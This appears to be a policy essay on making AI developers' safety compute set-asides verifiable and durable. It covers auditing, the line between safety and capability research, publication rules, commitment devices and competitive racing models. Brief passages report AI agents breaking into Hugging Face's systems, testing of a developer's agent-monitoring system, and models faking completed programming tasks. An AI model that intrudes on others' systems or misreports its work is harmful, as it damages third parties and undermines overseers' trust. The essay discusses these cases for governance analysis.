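The board thinks outsiders can now, or will soon be able to, verify the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and running models. Its experts disagreed about how hard it would be to build checks into the chips so that rival states could monitor each other. Their views ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A government that regulates companies on its own territory has an easier task, because it can demand documents and punish people who falsify them.

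### Customers or research

Gan, citing Heim and colleagues, notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Shavit wanted firmware on the chips to save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector which training run had produced the snapshots.

More recent work tries to detect training from outside the chip, without the developer's help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip ran a model or sat idle. Software then flagged any later activity that didn't resemble those recordings. It caught nearly all of the hidden training, usually within seconds, even when the training ran in short bursts between permitted jobs. Earlier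 detectors, which had learned from labelled examples of training, also did well in ordinary conditions but missed much more of the training that operators disguised in unfamiliar ways.

Kimpson's method depends on the operator running only permitted work while the inspector records it. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can learn to accept training as normal, and the inspector gets no warning. He also tested the method on only one chip with a small model, and not against an operator who adapted to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) attempts something similar for a whole data centre, but with simulated power data.

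Detecting training, even perfectly, would not show an auditor how much compute serves customers, because a lot of research consists of running existing models to test them, generate training data or have AI agents write code. An agent running a developer's experiments can use as much power as one working for a paying customer.

To separate the two, an auditor needs business records, such as logs of requests and the payments that match them. A developer could still evade this check, for example by selling cheap access to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. It would give auditors extensive internal access to check compliance, though it thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties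 were harsh.

### Safety or capability

An auditor can't tell from any of these measurements what a piece of research is for. Safety and capability researchers use the same chips and often the same code, and one experiment can serve both groups. The developer's staff also know much better than an auditor what they hope to learn from an experiment.

Training models to follow instructions, for example, can serve both safety and capability. A model that does what its user asks is less likely to cause harm by misreading the request, and it is also a better product. Researchers classify this work both ways. Many tests of alignment measure how well a model follows instructions, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which used AI systems to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, treats instruction-following as one of the capabilities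 that a correction should not damage.

Interpretability research can also serve both safety and capability. A researcher who finds the part of a model that is active when it deceives someone might build a lie detector. A colleague might use the same tools to learn why the model fails at long calculations, and then fix the training method. An auditor who reviewed the lie detector project while it was running would be right to call it safety research, but would miss the capability gain six months later.

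Automated testing raises the same problem. A program that generates thousands of situations in which a model might cheat also generates thousands of examples for training it not to cheat. If the cheating consisted of pretending to have finished a programming task, the corrected model will be both more honest and better at programming. Side effects are also hard to measure. *Automated Researchers* checked capabilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and it acknowledges that its methods may have harmed other capabilities. An auditor looking for hidden gains would also have too many capabilities to test.

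Rules of thumb can help an auditor classify some work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. By that standard, a team that spends a month trying to break a safeguard is clearly doing safety work. A team that trains the model to be more reliable is harder to classify, because customers also want fewer failures.

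People also disagree about which harms safety research should prevent. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harm caused by a competent system pursuing the wrong aim from harm caused by an incompetent system. Someone worried about incompetence may see reducing false statements as important safety work, while someone worried about a model escaping human control may see the same work as product development. An auditor can't settle that disagreement by examining compute records, so whoever writes the rule has to say which harms count.

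### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments about definitions with a measurement. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. If more capable models always score higher on a safety test, a developer can train a larger model and claim that its higher score shows it is safer.

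They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve capability tests into one score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

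| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising capable models | 78% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37% |
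| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so several of the safety tests tracked general capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. These figures come from models more than two years old and may differ for current ones.

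An auditor could use this method to reject weak evidence. If a developer's only evidence that a project was safety research is a higher TruthfulQA score, the auditor should ask whether a larger model would have scored as high. But knowing how Ren and colleagues classified a test isn't enough to classify a project that improves scores on it. A project could reduce sycophancy, which tends to get worse as models improve, and still produce a training trick that makes the next model more capable. Another could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without improving anything else.

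The choice of measure can also change the answer. Ren and colleagues examined calibration, or whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration had a 95.5 percent correlation with the accuracy of language models, and another had 20.1 percent. A developer that could choose its measure after seeing the results could easily make a project look distinct from capability research.

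Developers can reasonably reply by citing the later distinction between harms from competence and harms from incompetence. If a model causes harm by giving false medical advice, a more capable model may well be safer, so we would expect safety and capability to be highly correlated. OpenAI made a similar claim in its 2024 safety update when it credited smarter models with fewer factual errors. But this is a weak argument for counting the compute toward a set-aside, because the developer would have built the smarter model anyway.

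### Checking publication instead of purpose

The AI Futures Project's publication rule would avoid most of this. It would operate roughly as follows.

1. The developer runs research on the compute that it counts toward the floor.
2. It publishes the results of all that research, along with the code, except for parts that the auditors have approved in advance as secret. Code that would reveal a model's architecture is one example.
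3. A researcher who wants to withhold more can appeal to the auditors, who see the complete records and must make sure that any capability progress becomes public.
4. The regulator measures how capable the developer's models are, to help it decide when to adjust the rule.

A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay for the work and then share the benefit with its competitors by publishing the results. The AI Futures Project expects this to remove the incentive to cheat. Publication would also let outsiders spot blatant cheating, such as an ordinary training run described as a safety experiment.

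Suppose a developer must use a block of compute for safety and is choosing between a capability project and a safety project. The table gives invented values for what each project's result would be worth to the developer.

| Project | Result kept secret | Result published |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 1 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 |

If the developer can call either project safety research and keep the result secret, it will choose the capability project, which is worth 10 to it, over the safety project, which is worth 3. If it has to publish, the capability project's value falls to 1, because rivals can copy the result and compete with it. The safety project's value falls only to 2, because the developer's own models are still safer after others adopt the method, so the developer chooses the safety project.

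The floor makes the developer spend the compute either way, so its cost does not affect the choice between a safety project and a capability project. The rule works only if a published capability result is worth less to the developer than a published safety result. Suppose a head start in using its own discovery made the published capability result worth 3 to the developer instead of 1. The developer would then choose the capability project, even though its rivals would also benefit.

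Small exceptions can have the same effect. Suppose the developer can keep a fraction e of a result's value private, and e is the same for both projects. The capability project is then worth 1 + 9e and the safety project 2 + e, so the developer prefers capability research whenever e is above one eighth. A delay before publication has a similar effect. If a discovery's value accrues evenly over two years, a three-month delay lets the developer keep an eighth of that value private.

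Publication also does little to prevent wasteful research. A developer could run a large, dull experiment that needs almost no staff attention and publish the results in full. Outside researchers would notice the waste, but an auditor who checked only for publication would have to accept the experiment.

### What publication would cost

If developers must publish their code, they have a reason to keep their best methods out of safety experiments. They might study an older model or a simplified copy of the training process instead, and the findings might not apply to the systems they sell. The AI Futures Project offers the exceptions as a compromise, but each exception also makes capability research easier to hide.

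The exceptions also require some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid. An auditor deciding an appeal has to work out whether the passage a researcher wants to withhold contains capability progress. That is easier than classifying every experiment, since most work would presumably never reach an appeal. But developers would appeal most often about their most valuable discoveries, where safety and capability research are likely to be hardest to separate.

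Foreign rivals could also read the published work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models competition between two countries. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That share comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement. But if the true share is anywhere near that, publishing more American research could shorten the American lead.

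The AI Futures Project thinks it would be less desirable for the United States to publish all its AI research alone than as part of an international agreement, so its proposed domestic rule would require publishing only safety research. It adds that how much the United States would lose by publishing alone depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. The more competitors would gain from reading capability research, the more reason a developer has not to do it with compute set aside for safety. This discourages deliberate cheating, but honest safety work could still lead to accidental capability discoveries that the developer would have to publish.

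Some safety results are dangerous to release for a different reason. A paper that explains a reliable way around a model's safeguards would help other developers repair theirs, but it would also help criminals until those repairs were finished. The rule would need a separate exception for such work, and auditors would have to decide how long the exception lasted.

### Auditors who judge the work

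The AI Futures Project describes another option as competitive with its own proposal. The developer would keep its safety research private, and outside auditors would verify that the compute went to safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability discoveries from that research in its leading models. The regulator would adjust the floor based on those gains.

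An auditor could estimate some of the capability benefits of safety research by experiment. Suppose a safety project that used 1 unit of compute produced a new training method. The developer could train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same score. If the method saved 2 percent and the developer used 40 units a year on training, the method would save 0.8 units a year, nearly as much as the project used. However, the result might not hold for larger models, and the auditor would have to predict whether the developer would use the method.

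Auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If they picked 200 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and judged that 10 percent were really capability research, the sampling error would be only about 4 percentage points either way. The greater uncertainty would come from their judgement. If two competent auditors disagreed about a third of the jobs, examining 2,000 jobs instead of 200 would not resolve the disagreement.

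Outside reviewers could measure that disagreement now. Anthropic based its 6 percent figure on its own best-effort labels, and reviewers could classify a sample of the same jobs without seeing those labels, then compare the results. If the reviewers mostly agreed with each other and with Anthropic, this kind of audit would look much more practical. If they didn't, the case for the publication rule would be stronger, despite its drawbacks.

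Private review avoids giving discoveries to rivals and lets researchers use the developer's real production methods. But the public would have to trust the auditors' classifications, and a developer with much to gain from a favourable decision would pressure them. Chinese companies passed off office costs as research to get a tax cut, even though it required a special audit, and office costs are easier to tell from research than capability research is from safety research.

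### The auditors available now

Outside evaluators have only recently begun to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In one, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The tests exposed several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within a day.

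The other case followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An auditor of safety compute would face the same difficulty with the volume of records, and could not do the job without infrastructure data.

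In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators start by checking how agents are monitored, what agents are allowed to do, and whether models are aligned. They mention checking compliance with agreements to slow development only as a possible later use. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors also begin with alignment and safeguards.

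Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. By 15 October it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

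Those limits matter more for a compute audit than for the work METR is doing now. Without customer data, METR would have to use billing records and anonymised request counts to verify external inference. Without details of the architecture, it would struggle to judge whether a safety project had improved the design of Anthropic's next model. There are good reasons for both restrictions, but a regulator could probably negotiate narrower ones, such as a rule that lets one auditor see the architecture on a company computer but take no notes away.

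Six people could handle the sampling. If each reviewed ten jobs a day, they would cover 300 a week, more than the 200 in the earlier example. But METR's staff already have other work at Anthropic, and every other leading developer would need a similar team. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

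Reuters also reports concern that evaluators may not be independent, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. Both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also suggest making evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, as some bank examiners must.

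To enforce a compute floor, the regulator could choose the auditors itself and charge developers a fee. It could also have the auditors collect usage records continuously, so that a developer could not clean up its records before a scheduled visit. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its safety requirements. But the developers still pick the auditor, and the requirements do not appear to include a minimum share of compute.

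## What stops a set-aside from being taken back?

An auditor can confirm that a developer kept its safety set-aside last year, but not that it will do so next year. A company can make a promise sincerely and later find that it would do better to break it. OpenAI disbanded the team at the centre of its 20 percent compute pledge within a year of making the pledge, and nobody outside the company had the power to prevent it.

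### Why a good plan gets abandoned

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want people to live. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build a dam there, because people who believe this will build elsewhere. But if people build there anyway, the government will prefer paying for a dam to letting the houses flood. People who foresee this build there, and the government ends up paying for the dam. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but not when it has to be carried out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between.

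A safety set-aside can have the same flaw. Suppose a developer gains 10 in the first year by promising one, because researchers join the company and regulators leave it alone, but loses 6 in the third year by keeping the promise. The developer gains 4 overall. By the third year it already has the 10, so it can avoid losing the 6 by withdrawing. If researchers and regulators expect this, they ignore the promise and the developer gets nothing. The developer would be better off if it could ensure that it would lose more than 6 by withdrawing, because people would then believe the promise.

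In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling showed how giving up options can help a bargainer. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would leave him at least $1,000 worse off than not buying. A seller who knows this, and prefers $16,000 to no sale, accepts the lower price.

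The penalty for taking back a set-aside has to stay larger than the savings, which is hard in an industry that grows as fast as AI. Suppose a set-aside costs a developer $1 billion in the first year and the cost triples each year. A fixed penalty of $5 billion for each year of non-compliance is enough for the first two years, but in the third the developer would save $9 billion by breaking its promise. A penalty of twice the amount withheld would grow with the savings and work in any year, provided the developer expected to be caught more than half the time.

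### Locked savings in the Philippines

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested whether people will choose to restrict themselves, and whether it changes what they do. They worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the southern Philippines, and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients, whom they had already divided at random into three groups. Marketers visited one group to offer a new savings account and a second to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. The third got no visit.

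Clients who opened the new account could not withdraw their money until a month they had chosen, or until they had saved an amount they had chosen. They could not change this choice later. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only added appeal. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28 percent) accepted. Among these, 140 chose a date and 62 chose an amount. Most also paid a small fee for a locked coin box to keep at home, and only the bank had the key.

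After twelve months, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos more in the group offered the account than in the group that got no visit. That was only about $8, but it equalled 81 percent of what clients had held before the experiment. The average includes clients who turned the offer down, so those who accepted probably saved much more than 411 pesos extra.

The restriction applied to withdrawals, and nobody had to make another deposit after the first. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs such trials, reports that after a year only about half the clients had deposited money. Clients with a target amount had more reason to keep depositing, because they couldn't withdraw their savings until they reached it. They could still get around this by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes and then withdrawing everything, but Ashraf and her colleagues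 found no sign that anyone did.

The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency or the death of a relative, but the client had to bring a hospital bill or a death certificate as evidence. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. A developer could write similar exceptions into a set-aside. For example, it could be allowed to divert safety compute to contain a security breach if an outside body confirmed the breach.

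### Real penalties and psychological ones

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reviews the research on such arrangements, which economists call commitment devices. It distinguishes between hard and soft commitments. People who break a hard commitment lose money or something else of real value, such as the interest on a savings account after a missed payment. The main consequence of breaking a soft commitment, such as saving in an account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", is disappointment or embarrassment. The two are ends of a spectrum, and the hardest commitments leave the person unable to choose the forbidden option.

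By this standard, a developer's published percentage is a soft commitment. Breaking it may embarrass executives and annoy staff, which can matter, but the company still has the chips. A contract requiring the developer to pay an outside charity for any shortfall is a firmer commitment, and permanently handing over the chips is firmer still.

People who choose their own penalties often choose ones that are too small. *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine experiment, in which clients agreed to save in regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. It reports that 55 percent defaulted, possibly because the penalties were too weak to change their behaviour. Innovations for Poverty Action adds that more than half the participants often failed to follow through in other commitment studies as well. A developer that designs its own set-aside can likewise choose a penalty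 small enough to tolerate, and it may want the good publicity more than the restriction.

However, a hard commitment can be a mistake. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a 10-mile training run. During the run, she may know more than she did beforehand about how much running will hurt. The contract makes her better off only if her original plan was right and the penalty is large enough to keep her running. Similarly, a developer might learn in the third year of a compute set-aside that its safety teams need more people and fewer chips. If it could not adjust the commitment, it would waste chips to meet it.

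Bryan and colleagues leave out commitments that people make in order to influence others. An AI developer usually wants both to restrain its own future executives, who may be different people under more pressure, and to persuade staff, regulators or rivals. The second aim makes an outside enforcer more important, since a private resolution can't persuade anyone.

### Who holds the money

A penalty is useless if the company can't pay it when it comes due. Laws that make companies save for future clean-up costs have handled this in different ways, and the results have depended a lot on who holds the money.

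Long before a reactor closes, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its owner to provide for the cost of dismantling it. For a large reactor, the Commission sets a minimum of $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on the type, and adjusts that amount for rising costs. Most owners pay into a trust they do not control, and the trustee can release the money only for approved purposes. When the California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, its decommissioning trusts stayed in place.

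An outside trustee can't protect set-aside money from a change in the rules. When the Vermont Yankee reactor closed in 2014, its trust held about $665 million, against an estimated total cost of $1.24 billion. The next year, over Vermont's objections, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the owner, Entergy, spend some of the trust on managing spent fuel, which the commission's ordinary rules did not allow. The money still went to dealing with the old reactor, so the loss was much smaller than if Entergy could have spent it on its other businesses.

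Coal companies also have to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Most buy a bond from an insurer or put up collateral, but many states let large companies simply promise to pay. After coal prices fell, three companies that had together guaranteed more than $2 billion of their own clean-up costs went bankrupt: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. During the bankruptcies, Wyoming settled for priority claims on $61 million of Alpha's $411 million guarantee and $75 million of Arch's $486 million guarantee, so only about 15% of each had firm backing.

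The companies or their successors replaced these promises with outside guarantees as they left bankruptcy, so the public avoided the worst losses. But the states had accepted the promises because the companies looked financially strong, and they learned how little the promises were worth just when they might have needed them.

Governments can also be poor custodians. In November 1998, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Many people expected the states to spend much of this on preventing smoking, but the agreement did not require it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the states received $52.6 billion in fiscal years 2000 to 2005. They spent about 30 percent on health, 23 percent on covering budget shortfalls, and only 3.5 percent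 on tobacco control.

Minnesota, which had reached its own settlement, tried two arrangements. The legislature put roughly $1 billion into endowments for health and smoking prevention, then emptied them in 2003 to close a budget deficit. A court had placed another $202 million with an independent nonprofit, eventually named ClearWay Minnesota, which was still paying for anti-smoking work more than fifteen years later. The legislature may have been less tempted by the smaller sum, but it also couldn't take the nonprofit's money just by passing a budget.

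A developer that promises to reserve some of its own chips is in the same position as the coal companies. The promise is hardest to keep when the company is short of money or falling behind its rivals. An outside trustee would help. It could hold cash and buy compute each year, or hold a long-term cloud contract that the developer has no right to cancel. The developer could pay in as it adds chips, much as reactor owners pay in while their reactors earn money.

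The trustee would also need a rule against renting the compute back to the developer. Many states sold their future tobacco payments to investors for cash up front, and a safety nonprofit in a budget crisis might be similarly tempted to sell its chip time to the highest bidder.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The company could amend its own policy, and Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would now pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

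Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It said the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that the federal government had moved towards competitiveness and growth and had made little progress on safety rules. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

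The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made most of it in 2023, when it already had competitors that had not promised to pause. The company had hoped others would follow its example, and it could fairly say it learned something when they did not follow far enough. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed its mind because of new information or because keeping its word has become harder. This would have been easier to judge if the policy had stated from the start what rivals would have to do for the pledge to lapse.

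### Two large holdings of shares

On 18 October 2026, shortly before its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which could give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. The board could choose to give the fund another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline the company has yet to disclose.

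The New Indian Express describes the fund as "a new entity within the company". A company can normally replace the managers of such an entity and change what it does, unless the fund's rules say otherwise. Anthropic has promised more detail on governance, and it could still bind itself by giving independent trustees control or letting an outside party enforce the fund's purpose. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

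The OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26 percent of the new for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It can also appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI's executives can't transfer the foundation's shares back to the company, so this money is harder to reclaim than money in a fund that Anthropic owns. But the foundation is less separate in practice than it is formally, because most of the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring.

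Neither holding is a safety compute floor, because neither company has to use it to buy a minimum amount of compute for safety research. Both holdings are large enough to buy a great deal, though. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, 5 percent would be $50 billion, while raising its safety compute to 25 percent would have cost about $1.9 billion over the first half of 2026. Both holdings also consist mainly of the developer's own shares, which would lose value if the developer slowed down and this alarmed investors. Whoever manages the shares therefore has a financial reason to prefer that the developer not slow down.

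### How rivals wear down a promise

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange, which illustrates why a promise is fragile when only one developer makes it.

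*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build AI that matches people at most tasks, and safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. As more companies enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they raced.

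One company's promise can still help in this model. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. But a company that can cancel its promise next quarter gives them little reason to do so.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a promise made alone would achieve. He compares the reward for speed with what he calls the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the total risk of catastrophe. If three labs chose a single pace together, they would accept another month whenever it was worth at least 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab choosing alone needs far more, because it bears only a third of the risk it adds and loses ground to the other two. With N labs, a monthly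 discount rate r, a measure κ of how much each month's head start improves the odds of winning, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the lab accepts the delay only if the month is worth at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together.

The table shows what happens in his scenario when one of three labs cuts the share of its compute used for capability research. All three start at 50 percent, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

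| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to every lab. The risk levels are illustrative, and Gan fitted the strength of competition so that labs would choose the 50 percent share he assumed. When he assumes a 25 percent risk at full speed, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points.

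Gan finds that when one lab makes a small cut in research, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. So the more competitors a developer has, the more likely they are to speed up in response to a small cut.

These results apply most directly to promises to slow down, like the one Anthropic dropped. Gan holds safety research at 5 percent of compute and lets labs choose only how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. A developer that took its safety compute from the share that serves customers could keep pace with its rivals, so competition would probably erode that kind of set-aside more slowly. But the developer would still give up revenue that it may need to buy the next generation of chips.

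### When a shared rule holds

A common rule solves only part of the problem, because each company would still gain by breaking it if the others complied. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when companies would comply without government punishment. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If either gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Both can keep pace with safety as long as each threatens to race forever if the other gets ahead of it.

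Whether the threat works depends on how high the risk is. When the risk is low, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so no threat can restrain either of them. At intermediate risk, both restraint and racing are stable, so two companies can end up racing even though both would prefer not to. When the risk is high enough, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

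In an intermediate case of the model, two evenly matched companies that both keep to the safe pace each earn profits worth 0.40 in the model's units, compared with about 0.345 if they race. But if one company has a small lead and slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Even a well-intentioned company would therefore be foolish to slow down without some assurance about what the other will do.

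Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can hide a stronger model for months, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if others find out soon enough. A safety floor that relied on other developers' willingness to match it would therefore need frequent reporting that covers compute used for internal models as well as public ones.

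In the earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, companies that stop can never restart, and each learns of the other's decision after a delay. If news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels faster, each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. And if each company thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, neither stops, even when both would have been willing to.

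A law can replace this mutual threat with a fine or a court order. It can also give companies some assurance that their rivals face the same cost, which is why Bueno de Mesquita thinks a developer might sincerely ask for regulation while investing billions to move faster.

### When the government takes it back

A legal floor moves the power to reverse a set-aside from the developer to the government, which has its own version of the flood-plain problem. The government wants developers to believe the floor is permanent, so that they order chips and hire researchers to meet it. But once a company says the rule will eliminate jobs or force it to cancel a model, the government may prefer to make an exception.

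The US Renewable Fuel Standard shows how exemptions can add up. The law requires refiners to include a set share of biofuel in the fuel they sell, but small refineries can ask for an exemption if complying would cause them disproportionate hardship. The Environmental Protection Agency granted 7 exemptions for 2015 and 35 for 2017. The 2017 exemptions covered about 1.8 billion gallons, more than 9 percent of that year's national requirement of 19.3 billion, even though Congress had not changed the standard. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a single waiver could remove a larger share of the safety compute that a floor was meant to produce.

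Developers also have more reason than the public to lobby about a floor, since they pay for it directly while its benefits are spread across everyone. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour the industry's approach to regulation. Not every company would lobby against a floor, since one that already exceeded it would lose little by keeping it and might gain if its rivals had to catch up.

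The hardest pressure to resist may come from abroad. In Gan's two-country model, a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both countries pause, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need only about 5.7, because it would have accumulated more chips. A violation therefore becomes more dangerous the longer the agreement lasts, and the case for abandoning the agreement will sound stronger. A safety floor that left most capability research alone would create much less of this pressure than a pause.

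A government may also make promises it cannot keep. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that must promise, before anyone knows how well safety research works, to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1 percent and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In his scenario, it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as he assumes. If the research is less productive than that, the regulator will have to accept either more risk or a longer delay that lets a rival get closer. Developers who expect this have less reason to plan around the rule.

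A legislature could reduce the temptation by writing the conditions for suspension into the law, much as the Philippine bank did with hospital bills. For example, the law could allow a suspension only after a body independent of the developers found that a foreign company was within three months of the leading American model. Each suspension could end automatically after 90 days unless the legislature voted to renew it. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, and a developer couldn't get the same result by asking an agency for a private waiver.

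## What does a set-aside tell outsiders?

Customers, job applicants and regulators can't see directly how careful an AI developer is, so they look for actions a careless one would be unlikely to take. Devoting a large share of compute to safety could be one of them, but only if careless developers find it too expensive to copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out the general condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

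### When spending separates the careful from the careless

Spence imagined an employer who can't tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less productive one is worth 1. Education changes neither value in his example. Getting y units of it takes a less productive worker y in money, time and effort combined, but takes a productive worker only y/2.

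Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't bother if 2 − y\* is less than 1. Productive workers will get the education if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < y\* < 2

The employer can then tell which applicants are productive by looking at their education. If education were equally hard for everyone to get, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

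The same reasoning applies to a safety set-aside. Suppose a reputation for care is worth $2 billion a year to a developer because it makes hiring easier, attracts customers and keeps regulators away. Each percentage point of compute moved into safety costs a careless developer $200 million, but costs a careful one only $100 million because it values the research for its own sake. Outsiders can see the true share, and they trust any developer that reaches a level they have chosen.

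| Share that outsiders look for | Cost to the careless developer | Cost to the careful developer | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | Both |
| 15% | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | Only the careful one |
| 25% | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | Neither |

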